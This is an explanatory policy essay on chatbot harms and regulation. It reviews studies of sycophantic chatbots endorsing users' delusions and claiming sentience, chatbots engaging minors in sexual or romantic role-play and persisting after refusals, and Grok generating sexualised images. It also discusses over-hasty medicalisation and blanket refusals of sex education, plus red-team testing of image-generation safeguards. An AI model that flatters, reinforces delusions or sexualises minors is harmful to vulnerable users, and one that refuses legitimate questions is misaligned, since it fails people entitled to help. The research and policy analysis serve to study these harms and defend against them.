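Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he may have found a flaw in Einstein's theory of gravity. A sycophantic model calls the idea profound and adds some technical detail. He takes this as support and writes back with more confidence. The model's next reply builds on that praise, because a sudden reversal would break the pattern. In a long session, he hears no other opinion. Persistent memory can then carry the claim into the next day's conversation as an established fact, and friends who doubt it begin to seem ignorant or jealous to him.

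Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this loop in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using 390,447 messages from 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. An AI model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated the probability *p* that the chatbot's next message would do so:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α sets the starting level, z₁ is the remaining influence of the user's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is the remaining influence of the chatbot's. Each new delusional message adds to the corresponding z, and its influence then fades at a steady rate. The β values convert this influence into a change in the odds. A matching equation predicts the user's messages.

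| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect disappears quickly. The effect of the chatbot's own delusional replies on its later ones lasts over five times as long, so it accumulates. On average, it added 1.09 to the log-odds of another delusional reply, which roughly triples the odds. This was the largest of the four accumulated effects.

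The equations fitted the logs much better when they included the chatbot's influence on the user. That makes it harder to argue that the chatbots merely echoed beliefs that would have grown anyway. But the order of messages can't prove cause. A worsening illness could have driven both sides of the conversation, and delusions were the reason all the participants were in the study.

### What real conversations contained

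Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) describe largely the same logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Most of the messages involved GPT-4o. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%, and claimed or implied sentience in 21.2%. Mehta and colleagues report that the chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, almost twice the users' rate of 15.3%.

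After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot. This doesn't show that romance prolonged the conversations, because users who were already absorbed may have written more romantic messages and more messages overall.

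The study recommends that general-purpose chatbots stop claiming sentience or expressing romantic interest to any user. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures against both, but only for children. The study participants who gave their ages were between 30 and 55. Washington bars chatbots from claiming to any user that they are human, but that rule wouldn't cover a chatbot that says it is a machine that has become sentient, which was a common theme in the logs.

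### What has changed in newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 excerpts from these logs, mostly of about 20 messages, to newer models. Another model checked each reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. The chatbots' rate of delusional behaviour was 86.2% in the original excerpts, but the researchers had chosen excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again, it scored only 50.3%. That is the fair baseline for GPT-5.4, which scored 15.6%.

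This is a large improvement, but it was not steady or shared by all models. The older GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3%, so OpenAI's models got worse before they got better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%, and one version of Grok 4.20 about 70%. Longer conversations remained a problem. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

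The replay is unfair to good models because each new reply follows the old chatbot's words. A model whose first reply would have calmed the user gets no benefit from it.

For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who was isolated, short of sleep and increasingly suspicious of technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 first treated the situation as a clinical problem on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Gemini 2.5 models never did. They ran each model only once, so the exact days could easily shift if the test were repeated.

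Safeguards that otherwise work can also fail when a user is delusional. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared matched conversations, with and without a delusional story, in which a user grew more distressed. When the open models validated the user, 73% to 81% of those replies were unsafe in the delusional conversations, compared with 28% to 38% in the others. The replies still sounded kind, but they confirmed the belief as well as the distress. It might be safer for a chatbot to tell a man who fears he is being watched that being watched would be terrifying, without agreeing that anyone is watching him.

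### Remedies and their costs

Training models to be less sycophantic addresses the cause of the problem. Winecoff and Klyman recall that an OpenAI update made ChatGPT more sycophantic and led it to encourage harmful behaviour until the company reversed the change. Training choices can therefore make the problem worse, and the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 suggests that they can also make it better, although those two models differ in many other ways. One drawback is that a model trained to disagree will sometimes contradict people who are right, such as a patient whose doctor has misdiagnosed her. Mehta and colleagues also note that bluntly contradicting delusions often fails. Clinicians treating eating disorders avoid arguing too. If a patient asked why she needed so many calories, a clinician would respond to the worry behind the question.

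A check across the whole conversation could link diet questions asked over a month or detect when a user starts to treat a theory as a mission. But it requires the operator to store and analyse very private material, and it relies on software to judge what people believe. Prophecy, astrology and a novelist's notes can all resemble delusion. Even Mehta and colleagues' trained human raters agreed only moderately, and when the software flagged a user message as delusional, most of the raters disagreed about a third of the time. Among ordinary users, a far larger share of its flags would be wrong, because so few of them show signs of psychosis or mania. Such a check is better suited to changing the chatbot's tone than to alerting anyone.

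Resetting the context by starting a new conversation without the old messages removes the chatbot's earlier claims. Mehta and colleagues' results suggest this should help, but neither they nor *DelusionEval* tested it. The user would still remember the old conversation, and many participants in the logs feared that a company would erase "their" chatbot, so an unexplained reset could strengthen the delusion. A reset would also remove useful warning signs from the chatbot's context, as it would in a suicidal crisis.

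Adam's Law suggests a more selective approach for 16- and 17-year-olds. According to the statute text on GovBuddy, an operator may leave memory on by default for them if it has effective guardrails. These can include stopping memory from reinforcing or extending earlier conversations on topics the operator considers high-risk. An operator could treat diets and grand discoveries as high-risk and still let the chatbot remember a user's chemistry course.

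Refusing to discuss food fails athletes, people with diabetes and people in recovery who are trying to eat more. Winecoff and Klyman cite a ten-day trial of a chatbot for managing eating disorders in which participants valued a place to talk without judgement, even though the chatbot sometimes supported dieting. For children, a reasonable default would be to answer questions about food without giving calorie targets or goal weights and, if a request is extreme, to ask why the child wants to know. That would annoy some healthy teenagers, but refusing to discuss food with any teenager would be much worse.

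Referral works only if the chatbot gets the timing and tone right. In Sterna and colleagues' 30-day script, Claude Haiku 4.5 told the invented user to step away from the chatbot on 28 days and offered little comfort. The researchers call its response premature medicalisation. The script ends in psychosis, but most real people who sent its first three messages would just be tired and stressed. GPT-5.1 made the opposite mistake. It comforted the user and explained his symptoms but never suggested a break from the chatbot. Claude Opus 4.5 combined warmth with advice to step away, which it gave on 23 days.

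The rule in Adam's Law against treating a child's mental health also covers diagnosis. When a child seems unwell, the safest response is therefore for the chatbot to mention what the child has described, such as a week without sleep, and suggest telling a parent or doctor, without naming an illness.

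## Preventing sexual exploitation of minors

Rules on chatbots and children often use one phrase, such as "sexually explicit content", to cover four problems that need different remedies. A chatbot may take part in sexual role-play with a minor. It may act as a minor's boyfriend or girlfriend without saying anything sexual. An image generator may produce sexual pictures of a child. An adult may use a chatbot to exploit a child who has never used it.

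| Harm | Already a crime? | What a design obligation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual role-play between a chatbot and a minor | Usually not, for lack of a human offender | A duty to prevent the replies |
| Romantic persona | No | Limits on personas offered to minors |
| AI-generated sexual images of minors | Yes, with a narrow American exception | Blocks that work before an image exists |
| Adult using a chatbot to exploit a child | Yes, for the adult | Refusals, detection and reporting |

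### Where criminal law stops

American federal law punishes anyone who entices a minor into sexual activity or knowingly sends obscene material to a child under 16, but when a chatbot writes the message, usually nobody at the company knows what it wrote. A romantic persona that avoids sex breaks no criminal law. Design obligations are therefore the main legal tool against both sexual messages and romantic personas, unless Congress passes criminal penalties like those in the GUARD Act.

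Grooming a child is a crime whether or not the adult uses a chatbot to do it. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the statute of that name, reports that offenders are using AI images to groom and blackmail children. A design obligation could require a chatbot to refuse to help these offenders and require its operator to report them. Adam's Law requires neither, because it doesn't cover an adult's conversations. Its rules on replies apply only to conversations with "a child user", and the harms it covers must come from "the child's use" of the chatbot.

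*Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that sexual images of minors are illegal in Britain however they are made, even if the child is invented. In the US, according to Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, the constitution doesn't protect an AI image if it shows an identifiable child or comes from a model trained on real abuse images. If neither applies, prosecutors have to rely on obscenity law, which doesn't always cover images a person keeps at home.

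That limit was central to a recent prosecution. Prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg of making such images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator installed on his laptop, and sending some to a minor on Instagram. They concede that the images show no real child. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) upheld the dismissal of the possession charge because Supreme Court rulings protect the private possession of obscene material at home. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor still stand.

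The ruling gives little help to a chatbot operator, because the operator's generator runs on company servers and sends each image to a customer. Prosecutors would still have to prove that someone at the company knew what the generator was making, whereas a regulator enforcing a design obligation would only have to show that the company had failed to build an adequate block.

### Meta's internal guidelines

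In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the Reuters story carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, but this ban did not cover teenagers. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

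Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He also admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta declined to provide the revised document.

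Senator Hawley demanded in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025) that Meta preserve its records and produce documents for a congressional investigation. Senator Markey objected in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* that Meta had used the guidelines internally and left them unchanged until the press exposed them.

Meta's explanation that the passage was an error is weak, because several departments had approved it. The document did say that its standards did not necessarily describe ideal or preferable replies, so Meta may have meant only to mark an outer limit. But people rating the chatbot's answers for training would have applied that limit, and engineers may have set classifiers to match. A chatbot that flirted with a 14-year-old would then have been following company rules. Tests can reveal the flirting, but a regulator has to read the guidelines to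 learn that the company had allowed it.

### Tests with minors' accounts

The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers. The most detailed count comes from a different product. In September 2025 two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published a test in which adults posing as children aged 13 to 17 talked to 50 Character.AI bots for 50 hours. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes:

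| Category | Interactions |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, self-harm and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

Sexual interactions were the largest category, at about six an hour. The groups campaign against such products and chose which bots to test, so an ordinary teenager might have encountered fewer. Even a tenth of that rate would be hard to defend on a service open to 13-year-olds. Two months later, Character.AI ended open-ended conversations for minors.

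Teenagers' own accounts suggest that many of these exchanges are unwanted. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots, all classified by software as relevant to teenagers. In 801 of them, about a fifth, users described personas that fell into romantic, sexual or gender-stereotyped behaviour. Some users had asked for a parent figure or comfort, but the chatbot made the relationship sexual. Stating their age or telling it to stop didn't always work, and some users resorted to editing its messages.

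This doesn't mean that a fifth of teenagers have had such an experience, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, and the theme also includes complaints that chatbots ignored a character's gender or sexual orientation. The researchers also inferred the writers' ages. In a check of 1,000 posts, 95% of those the software labelled as teen-relevant were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the teen-relevant posts.

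The accounts still matter for design because a filter that checks only users' requests won't stop a persona that becomes sexual unprompted. Namvarpour and colleagues also worry that a chatbot that continues after a teenager refuses may teach them that consent is negotiable.

Some of the same users defended romantic role-play. One had practised with a chatbot before telling a crush about their feelings, and another had used one to work out what they wanted from a relationship. Others asked platforms to block sexual material for minors but still allow comfort and creative writing. These are individual stories, but they are a reason for rules to treat romance and sex separately.

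### Duties in California, Connecticut and Georgia

From July 2027 Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures against three kinds of sexual or romantic behaviour towards a child user. According to the statute text on GovBuddy, a chatbot must not:

- engage in "obscene matter or sexual abuse material" with the child;
- depict the child or anyone else in such material, including in a "sexual deepfake";
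- express or simulate romantic interest in the child.

The deepfake rule applies when a 15-year-old boy asks a chatbot for a fake nude picture of a classmate, a problem schools already face. The law lets any child who suffers actual harm from a breach sue the operator, so the classmate might have a claim even if she has never used the chatbot. The rule wouldn't apply if an adult asked for the same picture, so an operator could comply by blocking these requests only on children's accounts, although that would be reckless given the criminal law.

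The law is imprecisely drafted in places. It defines "child sexual abuse material", but its duties refer instead to "sexual abuse material", and it doesn't define "sexual deepfake". Under the obscenity test that the Seventh Circuit sets out in its opinion, a work is obscene only if it lacks serious value when "taken as a whole". It is unclear what counts as the whole when a girl has talked to a chatbot for four months, mostly about homework. An operator would be wiser to block all sexual role-play with minors than to argue about what counts as obscene.

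The romance rule clearly prohibits a chatbot boyfriend, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a story in which the chatbot's character falls in love with the child's character. A child can easily take such a story personally, so a cautious operator would treat it as covered. The rule applies equally to a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old, and parents cannot relax it.

Most of the twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require reasonable measures to block sexually explicit content for minors. Georgia's age-estimation duty depends on the risk that users will reach features capable of producing such content, so a company that removes those features may avoid the duty. This is a useful incentive, but it does less to address romantic interactions, because a chatbot girlfriend that never produces explicit content might not trigger age estimation at all.

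Under California's rule, an operator with good filters can defend itself after a rare failure. Connecticut's "is capable of" test may not allow that defence. Some legislators will think that strictness is right for sexual role-play with a child, even if it means fewer chatbots of any kind for minors.

### Building the safeguards

The simplest measure is to restrict personas by age. An operator can remove romantic characters, or all characters, from minors' accounts. Meta said in January 2026 that it would remove all characters for teenagers while it prepared a new version. Any such restriction depends on the age checks described earlier. It also has to cover characters with innocent official roles, since a "mentor" or "parent" can become romantic.

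Operators need to check user-made characters before publishing them. Software can screen the name, picture and description, and staff can review doubtful cases. According to Global News, Fast Company reported that some of Meta's sexually suggestive chatbots resembled children. Operators should reject such characters even when the users are adults. But this screening can't predict how a character will behave after an hour of conversation, so operators also have to check its replies.

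An input classifier checks the user's message, and an output classifier checks the chatbot's reply before the user sees it. If the output classifier flags a reply, the app can discard it and generate another without ending the conversation. The output check is more important because the chatbot can drift into sexual content the user doesn't want. The input check can also detect a statement such as "I'm 14" and move the account to the minors' settings, which would have helped the users who gave their age and were still treated as adults.

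Refusing explicit role-play seems to be one of the easier safeguards to get right. Common Sense Media's testers found it to be one of the most reliable safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens, probably because explicit language is recognisable in a single message, while signs of suicidal thinking or an eating disorder may be scattered over several days. The poor results on Character.AI in 2025 were therefore probably due more to how the company built and supervised its product than to any technical limit.

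Romantic messages are harder to detect than sexually explicit ones. "I missed you today" could come from a friend or a lover, and a classifier needs the earlier conversation to tell which. No operator appears to have published error rates for detecting romantic messages. A low threshold for flagging them would replace some harmless affectionate replies to teenagers, but each mistake would do the user very little harm.

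An operator's main defence against AI-generated sexual images of children has to be refusing requests for them, including any request to sexualise an uploaded photograph of a child. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt point out in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that this material does harm as soon as it exists, whereas other synthetic content does harm only when someone shares it. Labelling an image as AI-made can help investigators, and a classifier that examines the finished image can keep it from the user, but both come too late to prevent that harm.

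In early 2026, weak blocks allowed users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to generate sexual images of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. According to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the episode led to investigations and enforcement abroad. The episode also prompted the US Senate to unanimously pass the DEFIANCE Act, a bill on AI-enabled sexual exploitation.

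Reporting catches some of what the filters miss. American platforms must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and a report from Meta led police to Anderegg. A chatbot's own sexual messages to a child would probably not require such a report, because no person has committed the offence.

Adam's Law partly fills this gap. Operators must let third parties, such as teachers or researchers, report child-safety incidents directly to the operator, and by 2028 the attorney general must set up a way for consumers to complain to the state. The first duty doesn't mention the child using the chatbot, but operators would be wise to give her a report button as well.

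Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that new rules from Ofcom, the British regulator, would require all platforms hosting user-shared content to permanently ban adults they discover grooming children or sharing abuse images, with some exceptions. Large platforms would also have to look for uncatalogued abuse images in publicly shared content. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. They would do little about an adult who asks a chatbot for help in a private conversation, because the detection duty covers only public content.

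### Keeping sex education and disclosures possible

A 13-year-old who asks how contraception works needs an answer, and a 14-year-old who says her coach sexually abused her needs one far more urgently. A crude filter might block both messages because of the words they use. A classifier could also mislabel the second as an attempt at forbidden role-play, because it mentions a child's age and a sexual act.

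Adam's Law has an exception for information about abuse but no specific provision for sex education. The law permits factual answers about puberty or contraception because they aren't obscene, but a cautious company may still prefer to refuse. Connecticut's test gives companies more reason to do so, because they can more easily defend a chatbot that never discusses sex than one that discusses it well.

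A better design lets the chatbot explain topics such as consent and sexually transmitted infections in plain, age-appropriate language but has it decline to play a character in a sexual scene. If the classifier detects signs of abuse in a message, the chatbot should take the child seriously, say that the abuse wasn't their fault and name someone who can help. A refusal that cites the rules on sexual content could make the child think they had done something wrong. The app shouldn't automatically alert a parent, since the parent may be the abuser.

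Fiction makes the distinction harder to draw. Some of the Reddit users in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues used invented scenes to approach painful experiences they couldn't describe directly. A chatbot that must stop a sexual scene could still step out of the story and ask whether something similar has happened to the user. The question might embarrass a teenager who was only writing fiction, but it would give one who was drawing on a real experience a chance to talk about it.

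An operator should measure both how often the chatbot joins in sexual role-play with a minor and how often it refuses a legitimate question or mishandles a disclosure. If a regulator asks only for the first rate, a company can get a perfect score by having the chatbot refuse everything.

### Testing when the output is illegal

Adults can generally test whether a chatbot will engage in sexual role-play with minors by opening an account as a teenager and recording the replies. They can't test an image generator this way, because a test that got past its safeguards would create an illegal image. The law therefore makes it hard to check safeguards that it expects companies to have, and AISI says that most companies have relied on indirect and imperfect methods as a result.

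One indirect method is to test the system with lawful content that is close to the prohibited material. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* recommends scenarios that testers can run legally. (Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.) A developer could also run the request filter with the image generator disconnected, so that each test produces a decision but no image. This measures the filter but doesn't show what the generator would do when the filter fails.

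Another method infers the risk from a model's separate abilities. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, suggests that a model able to depict both children and nude adults can probably combine the two. Removing either kind of image from the training data may not prevent this, according to preliminary results described by Mithani (2025) in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and her colleagues used automated filtering to remove about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children, but the model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses.

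Under the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers can designate AI developers and charities as authorised testers, including the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images. AISI and the Home Office are to consult experts on the conditions for testing, including safeguards against leaks and protection for researchers' wellbeing. *Crime and Policing Bill* (Hanson, 2025), a minister's letter to another member of the House of Lords, explains that the government widened the plan to cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

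The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also makes authorisation more important by creating a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The government says it isn't targeting ordinary AI developers, but the wording might cover a developer who deliberately modified a model to see whether offenders could do the same. People acting to prevent crime have a defence, but they would have to prove it in court, and few company lawyers would approve a test on that basis.

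American testers had no federal protection when Mithani reported on the problem in September 2025. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but a state can't shield anyone from federal prosecution. Thorn's engineers said they would do more of this testing if they knew which parts were legally risky. They now have to wait for authorised partners to tell them how their detection models perform, which slows the work.

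Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour that gives immunity for good-faith testing. The Justice Department could instead promise publicly not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for good-faith security research, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. The main objection is that offenders might pose as safety researchers. Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to a company's employees and contractors. Some people in Congress also dislike doing large technology companies a favour.

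The British system deals with impostors better because the government knows who the testers are before they start. But it doesn't scale well, because AISI expects only a small number of organisations to qualify, while any startup can add an image generator to a companion app. Authorised charities could test smaller companies' products, but this still wouldn't cover people who run a modified open model on their own computers, where no operator can block or report a request.

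## Measuring and limiting compulsive use

Compulsive use is use that a person struggles to control and that continues despite harm to sleep, school, work or relationships. A chatbot can contribute to this harm even if it avoids every dangerous subject, for example by keeping a 14-year-old talking until three in the morning. California limits compulsive use mainly through default settings, and New York through rules on how a chatbot may behave. Both states acted before researchers knew which features make chatbot use compulsive.

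### Signs of compulsive use

Much of the research starts from a model that the psychologist Mark Griffiths published in 2005. He argued that addictive behaviours such as gambling share six components, which the table applies to chatbots.

| Component | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts | Planning tonight's chat all through maths |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to change how they feel | Opening the app after every argument |
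| Tolerance | The same effect takes more and more time | Twenty minutes becomes three hours |
| Withdrawal | Stopping causes distress | Panic when the service goes down |
| Conflict | It damages the rest of life | Giving up football to chat |
| Relapse | Attempts to stop fail | Deleting the app on Sunday, reinstalling it on Tuesday |

Some of the six components of addiction are better evidence of a problem than others. When John Charlton and Ian Danforth tested similar criteria on online gamers in 2007, they found that keen players who had no problem also commonly thought about the game constantly and spent more and more time playing. Conflict, withdrawal and relapse were more central to addiction. A scale that adds up all six components will therefore count some enthusiasts as addicts.

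Researchers usually adapt questionnaires about gaming, the internet or human relationships by changing the subject to a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used two such scales. One measures emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The other measures problematic use, meaning excessive and compulsive use that damages health or social life. A widower who misses his chatbot badly during an outage, but still sleeps well and sees his friends, might score high only on dependence. Problematic use alone would be high for a student who stays up all night playing out an adventure story with a chatbot but doesn't care about its characters. Neither scale has an agreed score at which use becomes compulsive.

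Hours of use are much easier to collect, because operators already log them, but long use isn't necessarily compulsive. Fang and colleagues cite research in which people deeply involved in online games had better psychosocial outcomes than lonely people who played casually. Chats at 3 a.m. on school nights, or an account that its owner has closed and reopened four times, are better clues than the daily total, and they also appear in the operator's logs. The operator could then ask those users in a short survey whether they have tried to cut down.

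### The dispute over "addiction"

Researchers who call heavy chatbot use an addiction argue that it resembles gambling, because people delete the app, feel anxious and go back. Sceptics reply that a checklist based on drug use will make almost any habit look like an addiction, since most people use something to change their mood, such as music, running or a phone call. About half of Americans describe themselves as addicted to their phones, so the everyday meaning of the word is too loose to guide a regulator.

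The main alternative, the compensatory view, treats heavy use as an attempt to meet a need that isn't met elsewhere in the person's life. Namvarpour and colleagues draw on it to distinguish frequent use from problematic use, which they identify by bad consequences, loss of control and displacement of activities the person values. According to this view, a boy who talks to a chatbot because he has no friends at his new school will still be lonely after a time limit cuts him off.

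One view suggests restricting the product, and the other suggests replacing what it provides. Politicians have used the word for social media. Levy reports that in September 2026 Governor Newsom also signed a ban on "addictive features" for social-media users under 16. Adam's Law never uses the word, which is wise because both sides agree that lost sleep and failed attempts to stop are harmful, and a rule can address those without a diagnosis.

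### What randomised trials have found

Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 adults. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which paired a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (open-ended, personal or non-personal).

After adjusting for starting scores, the researchers found that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, and reported more problematic use. The link was strongest for emotional dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.04 for problematic use and 0.03 for loneliness. But the researchers randomly assigned only the voice and the topic. Participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, so growing dependence may have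 led to longer use instead of resulting from it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

The trial provides little evidence about extreme use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. At the start, average scores were 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, on scales where 1 is the minimum. California's two-hour daily limit is more than four times the heaviest user's average, so the trial can't show whether that limit is right.

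The randomised conditions had some unexpected effects. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, but after adjustment for time spent, they were less dependent than text users. That advantage faded with longer daily use. Personal topics led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones, while among heavy users, discussing non-personal topics was associated with more dependence. Dependence is therefore not limited to intimate conversation, which is another reason for the rules to cover general-purpose assistants.

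*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a later British trial, tested the chatbot's manner directly. The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it warmer or colder by precise amounts. The warmer, "relationship-seeking" versions simulated emotions, disclosed things about themselves and showed a personal interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 had a single conversation, for comparison.

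| Measure | Warmer versions compared with colder ones, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| How engaging | +7.4 |
| How likeable | +5.4 |
| How helpful | No clear difference |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |

The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations rose in every group, and fastest with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less. The comparison is suggestive, but most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and some sadness at a farewell is normal.

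Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to psychosocial health. The effects on attachment were modest, but participants used the chatbot for only a few minutes a day and hadn't chosen it. Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions, so a regulator who looked only for the warmest chatbots would miss the ones that people become most attached to. Neither trial included children.

### What users describe

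Reddit posts cover the heavy use missing from the trials. For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven communities about AI companions. They used a language model to find 8,207 descriptions of exchanges with a companion, identify the companion's role in each and look for Griffiths' six signs. The companion acted as a friend in 36% of the exchanges and as a romantic partner in 31%.

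Mood modification was the most common sign, found in 38% of exchanges with romantic-partner chatbots, and 15% of those exchanges indicated strong attachment. But disruption to daily life was most common with coach chatbots, at 25%, followed by guardians at 19% and friends at 17%. A chatbot that sets goals and gives instructions may interfere with a person's life more than one that offers affection. People may also look for a coach when their lives are already in disorder.

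These percentages are based on signs of addiction that the researchers inferred from posts, so they don't measure how many users are addicted. The researchers also needed little evidence to count a sign. When one user described being distracted at work after sending an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito, the exchange counted as showing both mood modification and salience. In a check on a small sample, the software's labels for addiction signs matched human labels 80% of the time. The researchers kept only popular posts from the largest community, a choice that probably favours dramatic stories.

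Namvarpour and colleagues' study of teenagers has a similar bias. Of its 3,930 posts, 1,730 mentioned problems such as guilt, trouble at school, too much screen time or loss of control. One user chatted almost every day and gave up sleep, schoolwork and time with people. Another woke to find the site unavailable and had a panic attack. Some felt guilty about pursuing a classmate because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, although they knew the chatbot wasn't real.

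### The defaults and the list of banned features

Under the statute text on GovBuddy, Adam's Law requires these settings for children from July 2027, and only a parent can change them:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Memory of earlier conversations | Off; from age 16 it may be on if the operator has effective guardrails |
| Push notifications | Off |
| Length of one continuous session | One hour |
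| Total time in a day | Two hours across all the operator's companion chatbots |

New York sets no time limit. S9051B, in the New York State Senate text, instead defines twelve categories of unsafe feature, which operators may not provide to minors from 1 January 2027. They cover a chatbot that does any of the following:

- suggests that it is a person or character who is human, alive or feels human emotions;
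- implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority;
- presents replies as its own opinions or as emotional appeals;
- flatters the user;
- raises the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response;
- uses health or personal information from more than twelve hours ago or an earlier session;
- deceives minors about being a machine without feelings;
- has any other feature that the attorney general's regulations identify as simulating companionship or deceiving minors;
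- promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
- encourages secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help;
- optimises engagement in ways that override its safety guardrails;
- produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

California limits how long a child can use a companion chatbot, while New York restricts the chatbot's companion-like behavior. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) cites the Future of Privacy Forum's observation that New York's 2025 law treated unprompted emotional questions as part of what defines an AI companion, and that its new law bans them for minors. An operator that complies fully may no longer have a companion product to offer minors.

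### Memory

Memory gives a user and a chatbot a shared history. A companion chatbot that asks how yesterday's audition went seems to have been thinking about it, and a user who switches to a competing chatbot loses that history. Namvarpour and colleagues identify this continuity as one of three features that make a chatbot feel like a social partner, along with responsiveness and apparent personality.

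The experimental evidence on memory is weaker than its prominence in the laws suggests. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied whether the model could use a participant's earlier chats, and this made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. This gives reason to doubt that memory strongly attracts users in the first month, but it doesn't settle whether memory makes a companion harder to leave after a year.

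California's rule on chatbot memory depends on age. For users aged 16 and over, an operator may save conversations so they can continue them later, provided it doesn't use the conversations to build a lasting profile. An operator may turn on fuller memory by default if it has guardrails, which can include limits on long conversations. The provision on saved conversations doesn't mention younger children, so a 15-year-old may be unable to resume Monday's chemistry chat on Tuesday unless a parent turns memory on. The law's definition of memory excludes educational settings, but that exemption may not cover a saved chat, which is more than a setting.

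Turning off a chatbot's memory doesn't delete anything. An earlier draft of the law, described in a 2026 California Assembly analysis, defined an "ephemeral mode" that would have erased a conversation from the operator's systems within 48 hours. The signed law has no such mode, so the company may keep what a child confides even if the chatbot can't use it in later conversations.

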